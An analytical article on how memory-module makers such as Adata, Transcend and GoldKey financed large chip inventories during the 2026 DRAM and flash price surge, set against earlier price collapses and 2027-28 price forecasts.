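In a hypothetical example that ignores assembly costs, a module maker buys a chip for $5 and sells it in a module for $18. By the time of the sale, a replacement chip costs $15. The company records a profit of $13 but has only $3 in cash left after buying the replacement. Taiwan's 20% tax on company profits applies to the full $13, so the company owes $2.60. It is left with 40 cents and the same stock it started with, one chip.

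Payment terms add to the strain. Business customers often pay weeks after delivery, while Transcend has to pay for its purchases "at once", its chairman, Peter Shu, told NOWnews and other media in May. A module maker may therefore need $15 for the new chip before it receives the $18 for the old one.

Suppose the company sells 1,000 chips a month, keeps three months' supply in stock and gives its customers two months to pay. The table shows how much money the same business needs before and after the price rise.

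| | Chips cost $5 and sell for $6 | Chips cost $15 and sell for $18 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months' stock | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Two months of unpaid bills | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| **Working capital** | **$27,000** | **$81,000** |

Selling the 3,000 cheap chips at the new price brings a profit of $39,000, or $31,200 after tax. But the company needs $54,000 more working capital than before, so it is $22,800 short without adding any chips to its stock.

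If prices then stay at the new level, each sale at $18 pays for a $15 replacement and leaves $2.40 after tax, so the company could repay $22,800 in about ten months. The strongest argument for lending to such a company is that the loan covers a one-off jump in working capital and ordinary sales can repay it, provided prices don't fall first.

Three Chinese module makers, Longsys, Biwin and Techwinsemi, show the same gap between profit and cash. According to *存储超级周期，正被自己反噬* (丁萍, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, they made a combined profit of about 31.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations used about 26 billion yuan of cash. Their inventory reached 81.5 billion yuan, more than triple its level at the end of 2025, and their borrowing rose from about 21 billion to 56.9 billion yuan.

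The three companies' results diverged in the third quarter. Longsys increased its stock by only 10%, and its operations brought in 877 million yuan of cash even though its profit fell by 44% from the previous quarter. Biwin and Techwinsemi increased their stock by 32% and 35%, and their operations used 3.8 billion and 7.0 billion yuan of cash. So the explanation holds up, but a company can limit its need for cash somewhat by slowing its buying, at the risk of running short of chips.

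### Keeping customers supplied

Module makers say they must avoid running short of chips. Han reported that Adata's chairman, Simon Chen, said in October 2025 that module makers' fortunes would depend on how well they could stockpile. Chen had already told Adata's sales team to sell sparingly and put loyal customers first. For the rest of that year the company could supply only strategic and main customers, according to 中時新聞網's *《半導體》威剛Q3營運4大滿貫 前3季賺1股本入袋*.

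A customer that cannot get memory from one module maker will try another. The Taipei Times reported that by March, Simon Chen was telling investors that Adata had won back former customers and that buyers had been lining up since September. If so, its stock brought Adata business it might keep after the shortage. Adata is also using its stock to attract small and medium-sized data centres, which struggle to get allocations from chip producers.

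At the Computex trade show in June, GoldKey's managers said a module maker's funding and stock management would decide whether it could get chips, according to 魏, in *〈COMPUTEX〉凌航因應搶貨 今年籌資規模上看100億元*. They said the producers usually deliver less than GoldKey orders. GoldKey held about NT$5 billion of stock, enough for three months, and aimed to keep three to four months' worth. It planned to raise NT$6 billion to NT$10 billion over the year and spend nearly all of it on chips.

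That plan was far larger than the stock target alone required. At June's prices, going from three months of stock to four would have cost about NT$1.7 billion. The rest makes sense only if GoldKey expected to pay more for each chip, sell many more of them or wait longer for payment. Its managers said the money would support long-term orders and customers already waiting for delivery. The size of the plan also makes it more likely that the NT$3.6 billion loan in July was a second loan rather than a replacement for the one in the May report, although GoldKey could have raised the difference in other ways.

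Module makers buy some stock for reasons that have little to do with rising prices. When a producer stops making a chip, its customers usually get one last chance to order. In 2025, Transcend placed final orders with Samsung, SanDisk and other producers for MLC flash, an older type that stores two bits in each memory cell. MLC makes up about 10% of Transcend's flash products. The company bought enough to supply its industrial customers until the end of 2026, 洪 reported. A manufacturer that has designed a machine around a particular type of memory can't easily switch, so Transcend would have had reason to buy early even if prices were steady.

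#### How much of the demand producers meet

At the end of October, Simon Chen said large cloud companies were getting only about 70% of the memory they wanted, and PC and phone brands about 50%. These figures support the case for holding stock, because a module maker could hardly expect to get a larger share of what it wanted than a large cloud company.

The percentages probably overstate the shortage. A buyer that needs 100 chips and expects the producer to deliver half of its order has a reason to order 200. If 100 arrive, the producer has filled only 50% of the order, but the buyer has everything it needs. Simon Chen said in October 2025 that customers were not placing duplicate orders. But GoldKey has described producers cutting orders, which would tempt buyers to inflate them, and neither Adata nor its suppliers can see how much memory a customer needs.

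### Agreements that leave the price open

Adata's long-term agreements with producers settle only the quantity, and the two sides negotiate the price separately, according to 聯合新聞網. Adata may therefore still need spare cash, even though it knows how much memory is coming. Acer, the computer maker, also agrees on a quantity of memory first and learns the price only in the month of delivery, its chairman said in November, according to People News's *宏碁庫存飆千億 陳俊聖喊「很不舒服」踩煞車*.

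The buyer knows how many chips to expect but not what they will cost. If a module maker agrees to take 100,000 chips a month and the price per chip rises from $10 to $15, its monthly bill rises from $1 million to $1.5 million. If it can't pay, it may lose chips that it spent months securing. A syndicated loan with unused credit covers this risk well. Investment analysts made much the same point about Adata's November loan, saying the credit limit would affect whether the company could buy materials in time after accepting an order.

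### Buying early to protect margins

A module maker that quotes a price before buying the chips can lose its profit if chip prices rise. Suppose chips cost $15 each and it agrees to deliver modules in three months at $18 a chip. It makes $3 a chip if it buys them that day, but nothing if it waits and the price rises by 20%. Contract prices for DRAM rose by more than 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

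Stock that covers a fixed-price order protects a profit the company has already agreed on, while a company that takes such an order without stock is betting on prices. This is the best reply to the charge that the companies were speculating. The argument is weaker when the chips have no order behind them or the customer can cancel or renegotiate. GoldKey said its orders came mainly from industrial and server customers but did not say how firm the prices were.

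TeamGroup's general manager, Gerry Chen, told investors in April that the company averages the cost of its older, cheaper chips with that of new ones so that long-term customers don't bear the full price increase, UDN reported. For example, 60 chips at $5 and 40 at $15 cost an average of $9 each. With a $3 markup, TeamGroup would charge $12, while a rival with only new chips would charge $18.

The policy may win customers' loyalty, but it makes the cash shortage worse. If TeamGroup sold a chip for $12, it would report a $3 profit but, even before tax, be $3 short of the price of a replacement. As the cheaper chips run out, the average cost of its stock rises towards $15. A company can keep offering such prices for long only if it bought a lot of stock early and can borrow to replace it.

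### Why Transcend wanted a bond

Transcend is the hardest of the seven to explain, because it already had far more cash than it planned to raise. Shu gave higher sales as the main reason for the bond. Customers owed the company more money, and buying chips took more cash. Shu described Transcend's finances as strong but said it still had to run its business conservatively.

The planned NT$3 billion bond was small for Transcend, equal to about 20 days of sales at its first-quarter average of about NT$4.5 billion a month. If its customers take two months to pay, they owe it about NT$9 billion at any time. Its NT$20 billion in cash would cover that, but would leave only about NT$11 billion to spare. The bond's 0% coupon also let Transcend borrow as a precaution without making interest payments.

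By August, some of Transcend's customers had offered to pay in advance to reserve supply, according to UDN. These payments would have given the company cash without a bank loan or new shares. But Shu said it was hard to promise fixed quantities when Transcend's own supply was limited, and that it would keep delivering according to customers' monthly needs.

Phison, the controller designer, was more eager for such payments. In April it was asking customers to prepay for the fourth quarter to share the cost of holding stock, according to NOWnews' *群聯潘健成斷言NAND缺貨恐達十年 狂籌420億爆買囤貨*. It had also arranged a NT$12 billion bank loan alongside its overseas bond. The article put the total at about NT$42 billion, although the two deals add up to about NT$38 billion.

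### More chips or more expensive chips

Adata's stock more than doubled in value within a year, as far as its published figures and targets show.

**Adata's stock of memory (NT$ billion)**

| Date | Stock | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 20 | Target |
| End of February 2026 | 30 | Reported |
| End of March 2026 | 36.4 | Reported |
| End of April 2026 | More than 40 | Reported |
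| June 2026 | 50 | Target |
| Third quarter of 2026 | More than 50 | Reported |

The figures for March and April come from SemiMedia, which also reported that DRAM made up 55% of the stock and flash memory 45%. Adata had increased the share of flash because it expected flash prices to rise later in the year.

Much of the growth in the value of Adata's stock after March probably came from higher prices. When Adata set its June target, it wanted to increase its stock by 25% in two months and expected contract prices to rise by at least 40% that quarter, according to the Taipei Times. Replacing its March stock at prices 40% higher would have cost about NT$51 billion. Adata reported stock worth roughly that much in the third quarter, so it may have held no more chips than in March, and possibly fewer.

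Sales figures support the same conclusion. Adata's revenue doubled from NT$26.1 billion in the first quarter to NT$53.0 billion in the third, based on the half-year results in 聯合新聞網's *威剛上半年EPS 62.46元 通過半年配息18元* and the third-quarter figure in its *威剛營收／第3季首破500億元、季增39% 續創單季新高*. Its stock grew by a little under 40% over the same period. At the third quarter's sales pace and gross margin, NT$50 billion of stock would last about four and a half months, slightly longer than GoldKey's target. Adata more likely added chips in the autumn and winter, when it was trying to reach NT$20 billion and then NT$30 billion, but prices were rising then too.

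Transcend attributed its own growth mainly to prices. Its stock had passed NT$20 billion by August, Shu said.

Customers' unpaid bills probably tied up nearly as much of Adata's cash as its stock did. If customers take two months to pay, they owed Adata about NT$10.5 billion at the end of 2025 and NT$35 billion by the end of September. If Adata met its NT$20 billion stock target by the end of 2025, it then needed about NT$30 billion more for stock and NT$25 billion more to cover unpaid bills. Its profit supplied NT$32.6 billion. The remaining NT$22 billion or so had to come from lenders, new shareholders or suppliers willing to wait for payment. This rough estimate shows how a company could make a record profit and still need a large loan.

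Adata's nine-month profit was larger than the limit on its November loan, and it sells standard products that many other companies could use. Both facts help explain why banks were willing to lend. A bank can get its money back even if chip prices stop rising, as long as they don't collapse before Adata has sold the chips.

#### A low dividend

In July, Adata declared its first interim dividend, NT$18 a share, which was 29% of its first-half earnings of NT$62.46 a share. The company said it had kept the payout low to retain working capital, according to 聯合新聞網's *威剛董座陳立白：DRAM明年仍短缺 NAND報價將短期震盪*.

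Even so, the dividend came to about NT$6 billion, slightly more than the NT$5.8 billion that Adata raised by selling discounted shares in the autumn. Adata could have skipped both and had about as much cash. It may have wanted to reward existing shareholders and bring in new ones, but a company in urgent need of money would probably have kept the NT$6 billion.

### What the executives stand to gain

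From the outside, holding stock for loyal customers looks the same as holding it for a better price. Shu said in August that Transcend was not selling its stock all at once because it wanted to look after long-term partners, and denied that it was waiting for prices to rise. Phison's chief executive, K.S. Pua, was more open about the price motive in January. Pua said the company had to work hard to avoid taking orders, and asked why anyone with ten pieces in stock would sell them all today if the price was going to double in two months, according to ETtoday's *群聯登上櫃股王！1專利PC大廠搶合作 斷言記憶體熱潮看不見盡頭*.

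The executives also benefit when others believe in the shortage. Customers who expect prices to rise order sooner and haggle less, and investors pay more for shares and convertible bonds. Simon Chen, himself a seller, said in July that buyers had almost no bargaining power and could only keep buying. On 8 May, the day after Transcend's board approved the convertible bond, Shu said that share prices were still low and that it was a good time to invest in companies connected with AI, UDN reported.

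Adata deals with all three big DRAM producers, so its chairman, Simon Chen, has better information than most outsiders. Analysts treated his opinions as a guide to the market for that reason, and also said his steady optimism about DRAM helped lift confidence. In late November Chen complained of too many "ghost stories" about DRAM but conceded that flash prices might slip in the short term. Shu also now expected memory prices to level off for a while, according to DIGITIMES. Those admissions deserve more weight than the earlier forecasts because both companies still had large stocks to sell.

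## The case that the stock is a bet on prices, and what earlier downturns did

A company that holds four months' supply of chips gains if prices rise before it sells them and loses if prices fall, whatever its reason for buying. Fixed-price orders may cover part of the module makers' stock. The rest is exposed to chip prices, which have several times fallen by about two-thirds or more.

### Why shortages turn into gluts

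DRAM chips of the same type follow a common industry standard, so most buyers can replace a Samsung chip with one from Micron. That makes memory a commodity, like copper or wheat. Its price depends on supply and demand, and brand has little effect.

Supply adjusts slowly because a factory takes at least two years to build. If producers underestimate demand, chips run short and prices jump, which gives every producer a reason to expand and the money to do it. CXMT, China's largest memory producer, made a net profit of 33.0 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, and was adding capacity, according to Kundu in *Memory prices tipped to fall as China starts flooding the market*. Samsung planned to invest more than 110 trillion won in facilities and research in 2026, eeNews Europe reported. No producer knows how much the others will add, so together they can easily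 build too much.

Producers are also slow to cut output in a glut, because much of a chip's cost is the factory, which they have already paid for. As long as the price covers the cash cost (materials, wages, electricity and other running costs), a producer loses less by keeping the plant open than by closing it.

Buyers' stocks make the swings larger. Suppose a computer maker uses 100 chips a month and keeps one month's supply. In a shortage it builds up to three months' supply over four months, so it orders 150 chips a month. When prices start to fall, it goes back to one month's supply over the next four months and orders only 50 a month. Its orders have dropped by two-thirds, though it used 100 chips a month throughout. A producer that took the 150 for real demand would have built too much.

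When chip prices fall, a module maker that borrowed to buy its stock loses money on that stock and has less left to buy the cheaper chips that would let it earn the loss back. Say it paid $15 a chip and the price drops to $9. A rival with no stock can buy a chip at $9 and charge $11 for it in a module, so the first company has to sell at $11 too. It loses $4 on each chip, before assembly costs, and still owes the bank $15.

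### Warnings from an analyst, a PC maker and a chip designer

Jim Handy, who runs the American research firm Objective Analysis, expects memory prices to collapse. In *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026), he calls the surge "temporary" and predicts that prices will eventually return to 2024 levels. He estimates that Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI spend roughly 40% of their revenue on data centres and other long-lived assets, and expects them to slow that spending if demand for AI doesn't grow fast enough to justify it. Many Korean analysts worry more about rising chip output, but Handy thinks a drop in demand is the greater danger.

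If this downturn follows earlier ones, Handy said, chip producers' gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero within about two quarters. At an 80% margin, a chip that sells for $10 costs $2 to make, so if costs stay the same, the price has to fall 80%, to $2, for the margin to disappear. That is consistent with the price forecast. DRAM contract prices roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, so returning just to late-2025 levels would mean a fall of about two-thirds, and 2024 prices were lower still.

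Handy was talking about producers, not module makers, but the same fall would hurt a module maker with stock more. The producer in the example stops making a profit on a chip that costs $2 to make. A module maker that paid $10 for the chip is left with something worth $2. It would sell some of its stock as prices fell, so its average loss would be less than $8 a chip.

Handy gave no date for the forecast and said the timing was hard to predict. A module maker that sells its chips within five months could make money for years before the forecast came true. Handy's reasoning is more useful to the module maker's lenders than to a manager deciding what to buy next month.

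On 19 September Acer's chairman, Jason Chen, denied that there was a general memory shortage and said that companies predicting further price rises were themselves holding large stocks, according to 聯合新聞網's *記憶體已不缺！宏碁陳俊聖：PC 僅有2類關鍵零件仍供貨吃緊*. DDR4 was already getting cheaper and ordinary DDR5 was plentiful. 聯合新聞網's *宏碁：記憶體缺料正緩解 PC下季續漲價、明年有機會反轉* reported that only high-end types were scarce, such as the fast low-power memory that goes with Nvidia's new PC processors.

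Jason Chen attributed the change to Chinese producers, which were expanding and selling cheaply while the three big producers tried to keep their gross margins above 80%. He did not single out module makers, but his remark about people who hold stock and talk prices up, which 聯合新聞網 also reported, describes the module makers' position better than anything Handy said.

Acer buys memory and benefits if its suppliers believe that prices are about to fall. Phison's chief executive, K.S. Pua, replied that only Acer was not suffering from the shortage, NOWnews reported on 24 September. Both had a commercial interest in what they said. Even Acer's Jason Chen was unsure about timing. He said that prices had probably peaked but might still be that high in mid-2027, and that nobody knew when they would turn. Acer planned to raise PC prices by 5% to 20% in the fourth quarter.

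GigaDevice, a Chinese chip designer, had warned on 29 June that prices were at a historic high, that further large rises were unsustainable and that its main products could become considerably cheaper. It makes NOR flash, which stores the start-up code in many devices, and older memory such as DDR3 and DDR4. 聯合新聞網's *重磅！陸NOR晶片龍頭兆易創新示警報價恐回落 這些台廠要當心了* noted that nearly all the large memory companies still expected shortages to last until at least 2027.

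The warning covered only GigaDevice's own products, which go mainly into consumer electronics, factory equipment, network gear and cars. Demand for these products is fairly stable, though the company said high prices had already reduced it. Prices had risen mainly because the big producers had moved capacity to memory for AI, so GigaDevice said they would fall considerably once capacity for these older types grew. It also warned that its contract factories might have even less capacity to spare in the meantime. Module makers with industrial customers hold some of the same kinds of chip, but the notice is weak evidence about DDR5 or server memory.

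Investors did not make that distinction. Transcend's shares fell by more than 5% at one point on 1 July, according to 巫 in *陸記憶體大廠突「風險示警」！台廠一片慘綠 華邦電重摔9%*. GigaDevice's own shares had gained about 300% in the first half of the year, and it included the warning in a list of five risks for its shareholders, so caution about its share price was probably one of its motives.

### What happened in 2007 and 2008

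The last time Taiwanese module makers raised money together just before a long fall in prices, Adata, then spelled A-Data, was also the largest of them, and Simon Chen was also its chairman. In December 2006, Chen expected DRAM to do better than flash in the coming year and to bring in most of the company's revenue, according to Lien and Lam in *A-Data: DRAM strong, NAND flash weak*.

Optimism was plausible because Microsoft was releasing Windows Vista, which needed more memory than the previous version of Windows. DRAM prices fell 20% in January 2007, but one source told FinanceAsia that the drop was something of a one-off, largely caused by an American PC maker selling off its stock. At the time, ProMOS, a Taiwanese DRAM producer, was raising money to expand a factory.

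In April 2007, Lien reported in *DRAM module houses gear up for fund raising* that Adata, Power Quotient International (PQI) and Optimum Care International Technology had announced plans to raise funds. They most likely wanted the money for inventory and working capital, since a module maker has few other large needs for cash.

The price of DDR2, then the standard PC memory, fell by more than 80% in about a year. A common DDR2 chip cost over $6 in late 2006 and close to $1 by the third quarter of 2007, according to DRAMeXchange's *Financial Analysis of three Major Taiwanese Module Vendors* (2007). Winbond, a DRAM maker, told its shareholders that prices crashed because supply and demand were out of balance, even though the phone and PC markets had grown steadily in 2007.

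Prices fell another 75% in 2008. A DDR2 chip with twice the capacity dropped from $2.29 to $0.58, well below its cash cost of about $1, according to TrendForce's *Major events in the 2008 DRAM industry* (2008). The price of DRAM per gigabit had fallen about 95% in two years, although some of that reflected the normal decline in manufacturing costs.

Producers lost more than $8 billion in the first three quarters of 2008, but none announced production cuts until September. Samsung aimed to double its output in a year and, in TrendForce's view, wanted to drive weaker competitors out. Governments and banks kept some of those competitors in business. Jason Chen describes Chinese producers in 2026 as sellers that care more about volume than margin, a description that would also fit Samsung in 2008.

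#### Adata

DRAMeXchange found that Adata's operating profit fell sharply in 2007 because prices dropped and it had excess stock. Lien and Lam report in *A-Data: No DRAM price rebound if no output trim* that Simon Chen admitted that misjudging prices had hurt the company's third-quarter profit. Adata made a loss in the fourth quarter.

DIGITIMES reported that the company also lost NT$1.97 a share in the first half of 2008, although it made a profit in the second quarter. DRAM producers as a group were losing billions at the time. A module maker can recover sooner than its suppliers because it can restock at the lower price once it has sold its expensive chips, while a producer keeps losing money as long as the price is below its costs.

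By then Adata was trying to limit its stock of chips. In December 2008 it sold NT$600 million of unsecured convertible bonds to fund its operations, according to Lien and Shen's *A-Data raises NT$600 million to fund operations*, so investors would still lend to it near the bottom of the market. Adata was still Taiwan's largest maker of DRAM modules in April 2009, according to DRAMeXchange's *Energy, Innovation, Excellence, and Integrity* (2009). In August 2009 United Microelectronics, a large Taiwanese chip manufacturer, agreed to buy new Adata shares, DIGITIMES reported.

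#### PQI, Optimum Care and TwinMOS

PQI, which also held too much stock, made an operating loss in the second quarter of 2007. Its chair left in July 2010 after the electronics group Foxlink took a stake (Lien and Shen, *PQI chair departs after Foxlink takes stake*). In 2012 PQI decided to cancel 40% of its share capital, or NT$1.17 billion, to cover accumulated losses (Hwang, *PQI to downsize capital by 40%*). That December an executive told DIGITIMES that PQI would stop making DRAM modules in 2013. The Taipei Times reported in 2018 that Foxlink planned to place PQI under a new holding company.

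The downturn was only part of PQI's trouble. DRAMeXchange noted that internal problems in 2005 had already pushed the company into an operating loss, and it had several more bad years after 2008. It is unclear what became of Optimum Care.

TwinMOS, another Taiwanese module maker, looked for a buyer and tried to reorganise before preparing to close on 15 April 2008. *TwinMOS to shutter business due to dropping DRAM pricing* (DutchDragon, 2008), an online copy of a DIGITIMES article, blamed the continuing price falls and noted that a module factory is fairly cheap to set up but needs a lot of cash to run. Most of the staff had already moved to Silicon Power, one of the seven companies in the May 2026 report.

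#### Why Transcend did better

Transcend stayed profitable through 2007, including in the fourth quarter, when Adata made a loss. This was not because its chairman, Peter Shu, had predicted prices correctly. In November 2007 he argued that price collapses are usually followed by rebounds and that a turnaround would come soon, according to Lien and Lam in *Transcend: No reason for a worse DRAM market in 2008*. Prices instead fell by 75%.

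Transcend's accounts show that it ended 2008 with NT$5.26 billion in cash, up from a year earlier, and only NT$273 million in short-term bank loans. A company in that position can absorb the loss if it misjudges prices. DRAMeXchange attributed Transcend's strong 2007 to higher flash prices early in the year and its own brand's growing market share, so Adata's stock of chips does not explain the whole gap between the two companies.

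### Adata's loan in 2010

The closest precedent for Adata's borrowing in 2026 is the three-year syndicated loan of NT$3.6 billion it signed in May 2010 to secure more flash and DRAM chips and expand its capacity. DIGITIMES, which reported the loan, also reported that DRAM spot prices dropped sharply late that month after the big module makers cut their own prices.

Contract prices also fell for months, especially in the fourth quarter, when Adata lost NT$171 million. Over the whole year it lost NT$143 million, according to Softpedia. That was about 4% of the loan's limit, so borrowing just before prices fell cost Adata its profit for the year but did not endanger the company.

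Producers had created that glut without needing new factories, by upgrading their manufacturing processes quickly while demand failed to keep up. They were relying mainly on such upgrades in 2026 too, so the long wait for new factories only partly protects a company with a large stock from another glut.

### 2018–19 and 2022–23

By 2018 Samsung, SK hynix and Micron dominated the DRAM market, and many investors believed that an industry with so few producers would avoid oversupply. Prices still fell by about two-thirds in each of the next two downturns.

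| Downturn | Chip | Price | Fall | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | DDR2, 512 megabits | Over $6 to about $1 | More than 80% | About a year |
| 2008 | DDR2, 1 gigabit | $2.29 to $0.58 | 75% | Less than a year |
| 2018–19 | DDR4, 8 gigabits | About $8.20 to $2.90 | 65% | 10 months |
| 2021–23 | DDR4, 8 gigabits | About $4.10 to $1.30 | 68% | 2 years |

The last two rows are the steadier contract prices.

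In 2018 cloud companies slowed their buying after a long period of heavy spending on data centres. In 2022 PC and phone makers cut orders because they had built up too much stock during the pandemic. The 2018 downturn is closer to what Handy warns of, because it also began with cloud companies.

Micron's results in two earlier downturns provide a test of Handy's view of how quickly margins could disappear. Its gross margin fell from 61% in the quarter to August 2018 to 29% a year later. In the next downturn it fell from about 40% in the quarter to early September 2022 to minus 33% two quarters later, partly because Micron wrote down $1.4 billion of its inventory. Only the second fall, of more than 70 percentage points in two quarters, was close to what Handy describes.

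Adata, TeamGroup and Transcend all survived both downturns, which is some comfort to their banks. But Adata in particular now has far more at stake. By the third quarter of 2026, its inventory was worth nearly as much as its total sales in 2025.

### Whether AI makes this cycle different

The usual reply to this history is that AI has changed who buys memory and how they buy it. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* argues that long-term supply agreements with large buyers could make prices less volatile and that producers' operating margins will probably settle above their past averages. Bertolazzi, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, also thinks multi-year agreements could make future downturns less severe.

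Producers are also earning far more than in earlier booms. TechInsights expected the three largest to generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, roughly 65% more than in the whole previous decade. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying its running costs and buying new plant and equipment. It would help producers get through a downturn without having to sell chips for whatever they could get, but it could also pay for the factories that cause one. Kundu reports that Kyung Kye-hyun, an adviser to Samsung, has said the boom could fade by 2028 and prices could return to earlier levels if producers expand quickly enough. His warning carries some weight because Samsung benefits from high prices.

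In earlier booms, people also had sound reasons to expect prices to hold. Windows Vista did need more memory in 2007, and there were fewer producers by 2018. Prices fell anyway, because supply grew faster than demand in 2007 and big customers paused their buying in 2018. Either could happen again, even if people use AI more every year.

But four price falls are weak evidence of how fast AI companies' need for memory will grow, because spending was far smaller in those booms. They also can't be used to predict when prices will next fall. A module maker that had refused to hold stock since 2025 because every earlier boom had ended would have missed its most profitable year.

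Long-term agreements may even make a downturn worse for module makers, because most of these agreements are with much larger buyers. Suppose the agreements cover 60 of every 100 chips, roughly their share in September 2026, and total demand drops from 100 chips to 90. If the large buyers still take their 60, demand for the other 40 drops to 30. A 10% fall in total demand would become a 25% fall in the part of the market where module makers buy most of their chips, and the value of their stock depends on prices there.

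## Whether memory prices will hold until the stock is sold

A module maker with four months' supply needs prices to hold for about four months while it sells those chips. But Adata and GoldKey keep replacing what they sell, so unless they cut their buying before prices fall, they will then hold roughly as much stock, made up of newer chips. Their loans also last longer than any one batch of chips, and GoldKey's July loan runs until mid-2029.

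### Contract prices in 2026

TrendForce forecasts contract prices every quarter, and news reports often quote its forecasts as if prices had already changed. The table lists forecasts separately from actual price changes. The third-quarter forecasts come from DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and the fourth-quarter forecasts from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

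**Rise in contract prices on the previous quarter, 2026**

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM, forecast | NAND, forecast | What later figures showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90–95% | 55–60% | DRAM rose 93–98% |
| Second | 58–63% | 70–75% | NAND rose more than expected |
| Third | 13–18% | 10–15% | DRAM probably rose about 20% |
| Fourth | 10–15% | 15–20% | By early December, DRAM forecast unchanged, NAND expected to rise only slightly |

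DRAM that cost NT$100 under contract at the end of 2025 would cost NT$379 to NT$438 at the end of 2026, based on the actual rise in the first quarter and forecasts for the other three. About 70% of that increase had come by the end of June. NAND that cost NT$100 would cost NT$333 to NT$386 on the September forecast, or NT$290 to NT$322 if its price stayed flat in the fourth quarter.

The slowdown in price rises is smaller in money than in percentages. A 12.5% rise in the fourth quarter adds about NT$45 to the price of that DRAM, nearly half as much as the near-doubling in the first quarter added.

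Long-term agreements also hold down the average price. By the fourth quarter, these agreements capped the price of nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. If prices for the capped half rose by 5% and the average rose by 12.5%, prices for the uncapped half rose by 20%. Module makers whose agreements leave the price open pay the uncapped prices.

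The third-quarter forecast for DRAM prices was probably too low. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue rose by 24.5% in the quarter, to $192.6 billion, and that the research firm Counterpoint put shipment growth at about 4%, which implies that the average price rose by about 20%. It also quotes Barclays data showing contract prices up 20% for DDR5 and 24% for DDR4 over three months. TeamGroup's August forecast of a 20% to 25% rise, reported in UDN's *十銓第2季及上半年獲利同創新高 上半年每股賺逾五個股本*, was closer this time than the research firm's, even though TeamGroup had chips to sell.

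### What changed in November

The spot price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell by about 7% in three weeks, from about $46.80 in early November to $43.32 on November 24, according to GSMinfo's *Цены на память DDR4 наконец начали снижаться после рекордного подорожания*, which used TrendForce's data. DDR3 prices were also falling. The price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was still rising slightly, by 0.55% in the last of those weeks, to $60.83. Retailers and distributors were placing smaller orders and trying to clear their stock, according to Thanh Niên's *Giá RAM DDR4 bất ngờ giảm sau một năm tăng phi mã*.

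Spot prices can drop a long way before they fall below the contract prices that regular buyers pay. TechRadar reported that the contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip was $27.50 in October, 5.8% higher than in September and still a record. The spot price on 24 November would have to fall another 37% to reach that level. At early November's rate of decline, that would take about four months, roughly as long as Adata needs to sell its stock. A module maker that bought its chips on the spot market does not have this margin.

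An earlier fall in DDR4 spot prices in 2026 was a false alarm. In the spring, distributors who had stocked up near the top of the market began selling off, and the price of a 32 GB set of DDR5 modules in China fell 27% in a month, Tom's Hardware reported. But producers did not lower their prices, and contract prices kept rising into the autumn, so a module maker that sold its stock in the spring would have sold too early.

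This time TrendForce lowered its forecasts as well. On 6 November it still expected DRAM price rises to accelerate in early 2027, according to TechRadar. Twelve days later it expected the rises to shrink over the year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, also cut forecasts for 2027, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*.

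**Forecast rises in DRAM contract prices, 2027**

| Forecast | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, 18 November | 5–10% | 3–8% | 0–5% | 0–5% | 8–31% |
| GF Securities, before the cut | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% | 27% |
| GF Securities, after the cut | 6% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

On 25 November TrendForce cut its forecast of DRAM revenue in 2027 to $1.15 trillion, 69% more than in 2026, according to UDN's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂*. In May TrendForce (2026) had forecast only $903 billion, and it raised that figure by much more than it later cut. Revenue could grow 69% without prices climbing much further, because prices rose all through 2026. Even if they stayed at their fourth-quarter level, the average for 2027 would be about 27% above the average for 2026.

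Two days later, TrendForce gave two scenarios for when prices will fall, reported in UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. In its base case, DRAM contract prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In the pessimistic case, they start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027 because server makers cut orders and companies along the supply chain use up their stock.

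The reasons are nearly all about data centres. TrendForce mentions tighter American policy on data centres after the midterm elections, limited electricity and new US export rules on AI chips. It also thinks Nvidia may lend less to neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. TrendForce published two scenarios because nobody yet knew how much any of this would reduce demand.

Pu expects a bigger fall, with the price of DRAM halving in 2028 from a peak of $16 a gigabyte. The fall could be 25% if demand holds up, and reaches 75% in Pu's worst case for producers. TrendForce gave no figure for the drop.

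The producers expect shortages to continue. In late September Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that supply would be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, and SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, according to Digitec's *Trendforce*. These forecasts differ from TrendForce's partly because both companies spoke before the signs that appeared in November. They were also talking about all memory, including HBM, while TrendForce's forecast was for conventional DRAM. Even so, falling prices in early 2028 are hard to reconcile with Mehrotra's forecast. Producers also have a reason to predict shortages, since doing so strengthens their position in price talks.

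### Flash weakens before DRAM

DRAM and flash prices both rose in 2026. For 2027, TrendForce expects DRAM supply to stay tight but a flash surplus to push flash contract prices down.

One cause is that Chinese cloud companies could not get enough AI processors, so from the middle of the fourth quarter they cut their 2027 orders for enterprise SSDs. These cuts were larger than the increase in North American orders. The Chinese companies cut their DRAM orders too, but North American companies bought those chips straight away. PC and phone brands also plan to fit less flash in each device to keep costs down, while some flash producers are still expanding.

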